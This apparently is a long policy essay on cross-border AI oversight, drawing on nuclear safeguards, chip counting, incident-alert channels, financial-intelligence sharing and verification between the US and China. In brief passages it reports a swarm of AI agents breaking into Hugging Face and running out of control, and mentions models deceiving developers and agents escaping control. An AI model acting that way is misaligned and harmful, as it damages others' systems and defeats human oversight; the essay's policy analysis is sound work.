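The IAEA aims to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. This can be difficult at plants that handle plutonium in liquid form. In 2003, Japan announced that the accounts of its Tokai plant were 206 kilograms short after 25 years of operation. Japan later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms by correcting its estimates of what had gone into waste or decayed. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the plant's measurements could not rule it out.

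The more serious failure came in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. These checks did not reveal that Iraq was also running a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. In 1997, the IAEA introduced an additional voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test dust and soil for traces of nuclear work.

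Governments can obstruct inspections as well as audits. They may reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. Safeguards are also expensive. The IAEA makes around 3,000 visits a year and spends roughly €150 million on this work.

In Europe, the IAEA shares the work with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors have checked civil nuclear material in its member states since around 1960. When European countries without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they did not want two sets of inspectors repeating each other's work, but other countries did not want the Europeans to inspect themselves. Under a compromise signed in 1973, Euratom collects the accounts and inspects the facilities, while the IAEA verifies its findings and takes some measurements independently. Since 1992, the two have shared instruments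 and tried not to send two inspectors to do one job, but each still draws its own conclusions.

The EU's AI Office could do for AI in Europe what Euratom does for nuclear material, and other regions could set up joint inspectorates. Small states would save money, and the international auditor would have fewer bodies to deal with. But if somebody tampers with a camera, every inspectorate that uses it gets false data, so the international auditor should always take some readings with its own equipment.

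### What an AI auditor could count

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted individually and have serial numbers. Suppose a data centre in H had 20,000 chips at the last count, then received 5,000 and removed 1,000, so it should have 24,000. If inspectors find 23,600, then 400 are missing, which is four times as many as the hospital attacker rented.

The inspectors don't have to check every chip. If they choose *n* serial numbers at random from a list of *N* chips, of which *m* are missing, then:

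chance of finding at least one missing ≈ 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ⁿ

If 400 of the 24,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 180 at random to have a 95% chance of discovering that any are missing. If only 40 were missing, they would need to check about 1,800. A missing chip may have broken, so its absence would justify counting the rest but would not prove smuggling.

This method covers only chips on the operator's list, so it has the weakness that the IAEA discovered in Iraq. To look for undeclared data centres, the auditor could compare the total number of chips declared by H's operators with suppliers' sales to H and with customs records. A large shortfall in the declared total would suggest that chips had gone to a hidden building or left the country. To protect operators' confidential numbers, the auditor might publish only whether the figures agreed.

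Reported training runs are harder to check, since nobody can count a run's operations after it has finished. The auditor could still compare the developer's records with the operator's. Suppose a developer tells D's regulator that it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the operator's bills show that it rented 40,000 H100s for 90 days. At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could have performed about 10²⁶ operations, twice the declared amount. The rest may have been used for failed runs and small experiments, which are common, or for a second model that the developer did not declare. The auditor could ask D's regulator whether it had noticed the gap and what explanation it had accepted. The auditor would not need access to the model or the training method.

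The check fails when a developer uses its own data centres, because it then supplies both records. Electricity bills would help, though they show only how much power the building used. Rival states do not trust each other's records at all, and methods for them to verify each other's computations are still under development.

An auditor could also take a random sample of the regulator's closed incident files, obtain the original records from the operators, and decide each case again. The sample should include cases in which the regulator decided to do nothing, since a careless regulator will have many of those. Names could stay hidden unless the auditor found a serious mistake. The regulator could remove technical secrets from the files, but the auditor would have to see a few complete files to check that nothing else had been removed.

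The most informative check may be the kind that Findley and his co-authors ran. With O's consent, the auditor could apply to rent chips under false names or through front companies, without warning the operators. If it made 100 attempts and the operators caught 60, the true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The auditor could then wait to see whether O's regulator noticed the 40 failures. The test would replace one of the invented numbers in the earlier coverage formula with a measured one. The result would still be somewhat optimistic, because real attackers may be more skilful than auditors and do not stop after 100 attempts.

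The United States might refuse such checks, but it has accepted something similar before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require states with nuclear weapons to admit IAEA inspectors. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other countries complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civil nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The offer became a formal agreement in 1980, under which the United States lists eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The IAEA has inspected only a few, since it prefers to spend its money where a violation would matter more. Most AI chips are at American sites, so an AI auditor with a similar agreement should inspect much more often.

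## Alerts, requests for action and secrets

Even if an auditor finds O's regulator competent, the regulator can't cut off an attacker it hasn't heard about. In the running case, the hospitals in T have evidence of the attack, and O's regulator has power over the operator. Someone has to get the evidence to the regulator while it is still useful.

### The first day of the attack

Assume H and O have signed the kind of agreement proposed earlier. O leads, the operator has eight hours to produce data in an emergency, and O has 24 hours to answer a request. The first day could then go like this.

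| Hours after discovery | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospital staff in T | Find patient records locked and call T's cyber-emergency team |
| 3 | T's emergency team | Traces the intruder's commands to an internet address in H's data centre |
| 4 | T's AI regulator | Finds O in the public register, sends it a request and sends H a copy |
| 5 | O's regulator | Orders the operator to keep its logs and identify the customer |
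| 13 | Operator | Hands over the account, the payment details and a list of the customer's other rentals |
| 16 | O's regulator | Orders the operator to suspend the account in every country |
| 18 | O's regulator | Reports back to T and H |
| 28 | H's regulator | Suspends the account at the site if O has not answered |

This would be a fast case. Attackers often relay their commands through other people's machines, so T's team might need several days and several requests to reach H. Intruders also tend to spend days inside a network before they lock anything, so even a perfect response on the first day would come too late for the first hospital. But the operator's traffic logs might show which other hospitals the attacker's machines had been contacting.

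T's message can be short. T should give the internet address and the exact time, because a cloud company may assign the same address to a different customer an hour later. T should also explain what happened, whether the attack is continuing, what it wants O to do, who may read the message, and whom O can phone at night. The message should leave out patients' names but include a few lines from the hospital's logs, so that O can check the claim. Without such evidence, a government could get a dissident's account suspended by inventing an attack.

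Only the operator, O and H can stop the service. T has no authority over the operator unless the operator does business in T, and the developer in D cannot switch off a copy of its model that someone else is running. U can arrest the customer, if the customer is really in U. Suspending the service immediately may be a mistake, because the rented machines may hold the keys that would unlock the patient records. O should ask T first, and the operator should copy the machines' contents before it closes the account.

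Police forces already have part of this system. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with about 80 parties, requires each party to run a 24-hour contact point. One party can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request to obtain the data. The United States has joined the convention, but China and Russia have not. AI regulators could use these contact points to have the operator's logs preserved, though the police would have no duty to find out why the operator's customer checks failed.

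### What companies have to report

In this timeline a hospital raises the alarm. The new laws on AI incidents rely on developers instead.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of such models |
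| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Notice to foreign regulators | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement | Not mentioned | Apparently not mentioned |

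The EU's AI Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". Specific deadlines come from a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

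California's definition is narrower. Its law covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if somebody is hurt, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Locking a few hospitals out of their records would usually fall below that threshold. New York's law, as amended, largely follows California's definitions.

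None of these duties would help much in the running case. Under the European code, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer in D may never learn this. The three laws put no duty on the operator. If T is in the EU, the hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours under NIS2. NIS2 also covers cloud companies, but they report incidents that affect their own services, and the attacker is using the operator's service without disrupting it.

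No law in the table requires anyone to alert a foreign regulator. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union, if they have an arrangement that protects it. California lets its officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. A warning from California's officials to T would therefore have to go through the federal government, where no one has a duty to forward it. But California must accept reports from members of the public, so a hospital in T could perhaps file one there.

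States can write a duty to warn other countries into a treaty. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive dust on their shoes. Within six months, a treaty was in force that requires states to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that a nuclear accident may affect, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. However, radioactive dust made the Chernobyl accident impossible to hide, and an AI regulator that kept quiet about a rented chip would be less likely to be found out.

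### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but have said very little about how. They held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the talks did not outlast the Biden administration, mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them without technical experts or authority over AI models.

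On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Less than a week later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". The White House also called AI "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers.

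The channel may have been little more than an idea at that point. A week after the announcement, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He said the September talks had covered AI agents that escape control, and criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

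There is no public sign that the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not say when it would happen or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to "the competent department". On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The two presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks did not cover the incident channel. Five days after the meeting, a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary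 in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due in November. The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has explained who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), experts call for named contact points, agreed classes of incident and an emergency procedure. One points out that the plan leaves out private companies, which would usually be the first to know of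 an incident. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

Even if someone answers an alert, they may lack the expertise or authority to act on it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the US and Chinese governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing advanced models but has no power over their release. The Treasury is close to the president but has a small staff and little background in AI. China has no agency with a clear mandate to judge the risks of the most advanced models.

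The channel would probably not help with the hospital attack, even if T were China and O the United States. Bessent described it as a way for each government to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but the attacker is a stranger using a third country's model on rented chips. The channel would be worth having just for cases like the one in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If such a swarm got into Chinese computers, the United States could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding by telling China early that the agents were out of control and which addresses they were using.

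### Asking another state to act

Under a procedure called positive comity, a competition authority whose country is harmed by anti-competitive conduct abroad can formally ask the authority there to act against it under local law. The United States and the European Community adopted this procedure in a 1991 agreement. The authority that receives a request is free to decide whether to investigate, and reports the result. Under a second agreement, from 1998, the requesting authority normally suspends its own case in the meantime if the other promises to try to finish within six months.

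The two agreements appear to have produced a single formal request. In April 1997, the US Justice Department asked the European Commission to investigate the airlines that owned Amadeus, a European system for booking flights. The department suspected them of withholding fare information and booking functions from Sabre, an American competitor. The Commission sent formal objections to Air France in 1999 and closed the case in July 2000, 39 months after the request, when Air France promised Sabre equal terms.

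One reason for the lack of requests is that officials who know each other can phone instead. Another is that the requesting authority has to trust a foreign one to pursue its own country's companies. For AI, the main obstacle would be that the conduct must break the other state's law. Hacking is a crime almost everywhere, so H and U could act against the attacker. But if O has no law on customer checks, the operator has done nothing illegal by renting chips to someone with a false name, and O's regulator can do little more than ask the operator to be careful. Requests for action therefore work only between states with similar rules, which is a good argument for the common minimum standards in the certification proposals.

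### How financial intelligence units exchange reports

Officials who track dirty money exchange information much more often. Banks report suspicious payments to a national financial intelligence unit, which analyses the reports and passes the serious ones to the police. More than 170 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, which some of them founded in Brussels in 1995.

Suppose a bank in U notices odd payments from a client to the operator in O. The bank reports them to U's unit, which asks O's unit about the client over Egmont's encrypted network. O's unit searches the records it could use for a case of its own and tries to reply within a month. It can also send information without being asked. U's unit may use the answer only for the purpose it gave in its request, and needs O's consent before passing the answer to the police or anyone else. The answer serves only as a lead, so prosecutors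 who want to use the same documents as evidence in court usually have to request them again under a mutual legal assistance treaty.

These limits are probably why the units share so much. Each one controls what it sends, and a member that fails to protect information can lose access. Egmont suspended Nigeria's unit in 2017 over its lack of independence and concerns about leaks, and readmitted it in 2018 after Nigeria passed a new law. Leaks also happen in rich countries. In 2020, journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 confidential reports that an American Treasury official had leaked.

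AI regulators could copy most of this. A month is far too long to wait during an attack, but it would be soon enough to find a customer who splits rentals among operators in several countries. The regulators could compare customers without exchanging full lists. European financial intelligence units have a tool that turns names into codes and compares them, so each unit learns only which of its names another unit also has. If the hospital attacker had rented 25 chips in each of four countries under one name, the comparison would produce four matches. It would produce none if the attacker had used four names, so the method depends on operators checking who really owns each account.

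### Testing models together

Governments also cooperate through a network of AI institutes. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. China was not a member.

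In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. A larger group then tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that the models' safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. A third exercise, in 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak private data, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

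Regulators need this work so that when D's regulator tells O's that a model is good at breaking into networks, both mean the same thing. But an institute tests a model on particular days, usually because the developer has offered access or published the model. A supervisor has to follow what companies and customers do for years, demand records from those unwilling to provide them, and order changes. The American institute has only voluntary agreements with developers. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told the institute in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations, so a foreign regulator that relied on them would have had to do without them.

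In the running case, the institutes could have discovered before release that the model was good at finding weaknesses in hospital networks. After the customer downloaded it, no institute could know what the customer was doing.

### Which facts can travel

Regulators would share more if they didn't have to treat every fact as equally secret. Cyber-defence teams mark their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses four colour labels to show how widely a recipient may share a message. Red is for the named recipients only, amber is for their organisations and clients who need it, green is for the wider professional community, and clear is for everyone. The scheme below applies these labels to AI incidents. No group of AI regulators has adopted it.

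| Information | Who should get it | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| That an incident is happening, its type and whether it continues | Every regulator in the network, within hours | Green |
| Addresses and software that the attacker used | Cyber-defence teams and likely targets, the same day | Green |
| The customer's name, payments and chip count | Investigators in O, H, T and usually U | Red |
| How the attacker got past a model's safeguards | The developer, D's regulator and developers of similar models, until they have fixed the problem | Amber |
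| Model parameters, training methods and sources of intelligence | Nobody abroad | Not sent |

The information in the first two rows would provide most of the benefit. A hospital in a sixth country can block the attacker's addresses without knowing who the attacker is. This information also includes little or no personal data, so operators and regulators would have less trouble with privacy laws that restrict transfers abroad.

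As with notices to H, O should be able to leave U out if the customer might work for U's government. A state may also want to hide an incident entirely, as the Bank of England did with the fraud at BCCI. If a regulator had to send the first row automatically, without names, it would have less room to withhold inconvenient news.

### What the IAEA learned from other states' intelligence

The IAEA has more experience than any other inspectorate in handling its members' secrets. After the agency missed Iraq's weapons programme, its board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could use information from member states. Governments have since given it satellite images, records of purchases and documents from defectors. The IAEA shows each file only to staff who need it, and keeps sensitive data on a network without an internet connection. Its most useful precaution is to treat the intelligence as a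 reason to look for evidence of its own. Inspectors can buy commercial satellite photographs of a suspected site, ask to visit it, or test dust from it. They can then confront the government concerned with evidence that doesn't expose anyone's spies.

Intelligence helped uncover North Korea's deception. In 1992, the IAEA's laboratory tests suggested that North Korea had produced plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites. In February 1993, Hans Blix had the photographs shown to the IAEA's board in a closed session. They persuaded the board to support his demand to inspect the sites, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

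Member states' intelligence can also be false. In February 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. IAEA staff compared the names, dates and letterheads with public information and quickly recognised the documents as forgeries. Iran complained about having to answer accusations based on documents that the IAEA could not give it, because the governments that supplied them would not allow it. An operator accused of serving an attacker would be in a similar position if O's regulator relied on foreign intelligence. O should therefore use such a tip to decide which customer accounts to examine, and punish the operator only for what the accounts show.

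States still withhold the information they most want to use themselves. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. The United States had known about the building beforehand, but it waited until April 2008 to tell the IAEA that it had been a nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. The inspectors found traces of processed uranium, but the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. An earlier tip might have let the agency inspect the original building.

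With AI, governments would probably withhold information about accidents in military projects, the methods they use to track hackers, and software flaws they want to exploit. The US National Security Agency, for example, reportedly knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and used it for spying. It told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, including hospitals. The agency could have had the flaw fixed years earlier through an ordinary software update, without revealing its methods, but it would have lost a way to spy.

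## When the responsible state cannot or will not monitor

An alert achieves nothing if nobody in O acts on it. O's regulator may have no engineers who can read the operator's records, or its government may prefer that the regulator not look, because light supervision attracts customers. More engineers would solve the first problem but not the second. O may also monitor well but fail to convince a rival that it has. In other cases there is no company to supervise, because the attacker runs a downloaded model on privately owned machines or because a government runs the project itself.

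### Too few engineers

Under the first-day timetable for an attack, someone at O's regulator must be available to answer at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Six small states would need 30 people to do this separately, or five if they shared one post.

Small states already pool regulators in aviation. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority regulates flying for six island states, including Grenada and Saint Lucia. This gives them inspectors that none of them could easily afford alone, but when the authority fails, all of them are affected. When the FAA gave it the lower of its two ratings in 2020, the rating applied to all six. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, based in Vanuatu, supplies inspectors and advice to about ten island states, whose own authorities still issue and withdraw the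 certificates. Governments give up less power this way, though a minister can ignore the advice.

A state could instead ask an international body to do the monitoring, such as Trager's proposed International AI Organization. The IAEA's safeguards spending averages about €50,000 a visit. If data-centre inspections cost the same, ten a year would cost H €500,000, roughly the cost of employing five well-paid engineers. The inspectors could count chips and check records, but they would not be available to answer T's calls at night.

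Another state can also help. In 2003 Britain's aviation regulator set up a subsidiary, Air Safety Support International, to oversee aviation in the British overseas territories. The subsidiary regulates flights itself in territories that cannot, such as Montserrat. Independent states would find this harder to accept, especially from the home state of the company under inspection. American engineers on loan to H, for example, would spend most of their time inspecting American operators. H would do better to borrow engineers from a state with no large cloud companies, and have them work under H's law and report to H.

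For most small host states, the cheapest combination is probably a regional regulator that responds to inquiries and keeps the records, plus international inspectors for occasional counts.

### A government that prefers not to look

Some small countries register foreign ships for a fee and supervise them lightly. A state could treat data centres or cloud companies the same way.

Other states would first have to establish that the responsible state was failing to monitor. Neglect is hard to see from abroad, so a fallback procedure needs triggers that outsiders can observe. For example, O might refuse an audit, miss the 24-hour deadline in three attacks in a year, or do nothing after an auditor's fake customers get past its operators.

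The International Criminal Court has to make a similar judgement, because it can take a case only if the state concerned is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to handle it. Its statute lists signs of unwillingness, such as unjustified delay or proceedings meant to shield the suspect. A state has one month after the prosecutor's notice to say that it is investigating. If the prosecutor defers to that investigation, the prosecutor can review the decision after six months.

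The procedure below adapts this to AI. No group of states has adopted it, and the time limits are guesses.

| Stage | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Day 1 | H or T names the trigger and sends O the evidence |
| Answer | By day 30 | O disputes the facts, publishes a plan to fix the problem, or accepts outside help |
| Decision | By day 60 | Experts from states without large operators decide whether the trigger occurred and whether O's plan is serious |
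| Transfer | From day 90, for one year | H becomes lead regulator for the operator's sites in H; T stops accepting O's customer checks in place of its own |
| Border measures | If the operator still withholds records | Market states stop its sales, and S stops its chip shipments |

These limits are for a regulator that keeps failing. During an attack, H would still be able to suspend the customer after 24 hours.

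The transfer takes no legal power away from O, which can still give orders to its own company, but other states stop relying on O. H would require the operator to keep the accounts for its local sites in H, and every state would act on its own territory. The European Union can go further because its members share a legal order. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority can ask the Commission to let it take over supervision of a company from a national supervisor that has failed to act.

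If H is the state that does not monitor, O can still order its own operator to check customers there. But no one would monitor H's domestic operators or its undeclared data centres, and the other states would have only the border measures.

Fishing shows how those measures might work. Since 2010 the EU has been able to issue a warning, called a yellow card, to a country that tolerates illegal fishing. If the country doesn't improve, a red card bans imports of fish caught by its vessels. Belize, Cambodia and Guinea got red cards in 2014. Belize reformed its ship registry and had its red card lifted within the year, while Cambodia's stayed in place for many years. Thailand, a much bigger exporter, got a yellow card in 2015, rewrote its fishing laws and had the warning lifted in 2019. The threat seems to work on countries that sell a lot to Europe and whose governments can control their fleets.

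The cards also show that such a power can be used selectively. By 2024 the EU had warned Taiwan and South Korea but never China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet. An AI procedure could be just as unfair, or worse, because if T has cloud companies of its own, a finding against O would send them customers. The experts should therefore come from states without large operators, and the transfer should expire unless the experts renew it. T should also have to apply the same customer checks to its own companies. Like certification, the procedure would have little force against the United States. If an American regulator fails, the host states' control of their own territory is the more realistic fallback.

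A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has a faster procedure for a different danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning large training runs worldwide because they fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days for an explanation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the dispute continued, a council initially made up of the United States and China could order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

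As a last resort, the draft lets a member sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of states that never joined. The member could act on its own judgement, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Against a state outside the treaty, this is global enforcement by the earlier test. Scher and colleagues defend the power as self-defence and argue that stating it openly strengthens the deterrent. But the UN Charter's article on self-defence refers to an armed attack, and a training run is far from being one. Whatever the power's merits in the case of superintelligence, it has no place in a scheme for checking cloud customers.

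### Neighbours who inspect each other

Rival states may distrust a regulator that is doing its job. Argentina and Brazil had this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when both had secret uranium enrichment programmes and each worried that the other wanted a bomb. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites in 1987. In 1991 the two governments created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, in Rio de Janeiro.

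Argentine and Brazilian inspectors visit plants in each other's countries. The agency draws on a pool of roughly 90 specialists who otherwise work in their own countries, so it needs only a small permanent staff. The two governments share its budget of a few million dollars a year, and the top post alternates between Argentines and Brazilians. Under a second agreement from 1991, the IAEA inspects the same plants and reaches its own conclusions, which reassures countries that might suspect the neighbours of covering for each other.

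The arrangement has also worked when a state wanted to protect industrial secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying it wanted to protect their design. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on inspections in which panels hid the centrifuges while inspectors examined the pipes and measured the uranium going in and out. Inspectors monitoring AI could similarly count the chips in a building and measure its power use without seeing the models.

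Washington and Beijing would start from a worse position than Argentina and Brazil, which had become friendlier before their inspections began and whose inspectors could weigh uranium. Asia Society expects suspicion over access and verification to complicate the new American–Chinese talks on AI safety. As a modest first step, each country could name five civilian data centres and let the other's inspectors count the chips. The counts would reveal little about AI, but each side would learn how the other keeps records and responds when the numbers don't match.

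### Who does what in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft goes much further than the South American agency. It divides the work like this.

| Who | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Executive Council (initially the United States and China) | Approves inspections of suspected sites, appoints the technical body's director, and can veto its decisions |
| Technical body | Tracks new chips, sets monitoring methods, keeps a list of permitted training techniques |
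| Each member state | Finds and registers its chip clusters within 120 days, updates the register every 90 days, polices banned research |
| American and Chinese verification teams | Receive everything the technical body knows and judge compliance for themselves |

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve the run in writing before it starts. National regulators do much of the searching and record-keeping, but neither superpower has to believe them, which is a sensible way to deal with distrust between the two. The other members benefit much less, since they open their data centres to two foreign governments and have no vote on the council.

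The council's voting rule is a bigger weakness. A state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but only after every council member had agreed to the inspection. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Even so, no state appears to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, perhaps because a mistaken public accusation is embarrassing.

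### What rivals could prove to each other

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, brings together Chinese, American and European researchers. It argues that governments should first turn their aims into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "This data centre trained no model with more than 10²⁵ operations this quarter" is specific enough, while "Our AI is safe" is too vague. The paper discusses three complementary approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It warns that the mechanisms are at different stages of development and that finding ones the US and Chinese governments both accept will take more research and testing.

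The first label suggests people and institutions that examine what a company or government is doing. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, says that the EU, the United States and China all have some form of AI audit and self-reporting, but that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Employees know more, so whistleblowers and staff interviews may be better sources than visits.

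Proof-based verification presumably relies on computations that produce evidence about themselves, a principle Lawfare describes. Suppose D wants to show a rival that its model failed a test of hacking skills, without handing over the model. The two governments agree on the test program. D runs it on the secret model in a chip's sealed area, which signs the result. The rival checks the signature and sees the score but not the model. OpenMined, a non-profit, has piloted this kind of evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and says the developer need not be the only one to hold them.

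The signature is reliable only if the chip that made it is, so inspectors would have to trust a chip from a rival country, such as a Chinese inspector relying on an American company's chip or the reverse. Both sides therefore have a reason to prefer separate equipment around the chips, which is probably what infrastructure-based verification means. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sketches a system that rivals could add to existing data centres, and invites specialists to point out its mistakes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. Someone would still have to check the recordings against what the operator declared.

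*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors, explains how such a check might work. The operator declares its computing jobs. Inspectors rerun a sample of them on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and compare the results. Power meters are also used to estimate all the computing in the building, which should match the total for the declared jobs.

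Small errors matter in that last comparison. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a data centre with 20,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the meters are accurate only to within 10%, about 5 × 10²⁴ operations could go unexplained. That is half the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk but five times the limit in the MIRI draft, so the same meters could be good enough for a treaty that used the EU's threshold but useless for one that used the MIRI limit.

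### How soon, and at what cost

The three large reports of 2025 agree more than their different aims would suggest. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for rules covering anyone who uses thousands of chips for months: features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so verification could still work if one failed.

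In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare types of agreement, judging what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort.

| Work | Available now | Needs development | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, network taps and sensors that withstand tampering | New devices, secure clusters for checking, perhaps replacement of insecure chips |
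| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources; sharing of chips and knowledge, within political limits | Rules on what data centres compute, within five years | Verification hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides have checked |
| Scher and colleagues | Finding the largest data centres within days or weeks; inspectors on site | Reliable remote monitoring through chips, in two to five years, plus one or two to refit existing ones | Resident inspectors, moving small clusters, idle chips where checks fall short |

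Some simpler checks could be introduced sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for measures that the United States could adopt in about a year. They distinguish between checks on where chips are, who is using them, and whether the use is prohibited, and consider leaving some of the work to exporters or accredited auditors. These checks apply to buyers, though, and a rival superpower would not accept them from an American export office.

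Inspectors would cost far less than idle chips. If each superpower kept one post staffed around the clock at a data centre, with five people at $200,000 a year each, the two would spend $2 million a year there. The Carnegie Endowment estimated that a one-year delay at a 100-megawatt site would cost over $500 million, and shutting such a site for a year would presumably cost something similar. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a LessWrong blog post by David (in Somerville) (2026), argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. Better tools would let governments switch them back on. The author admits to not being an expert, but the point follows from all three reports.

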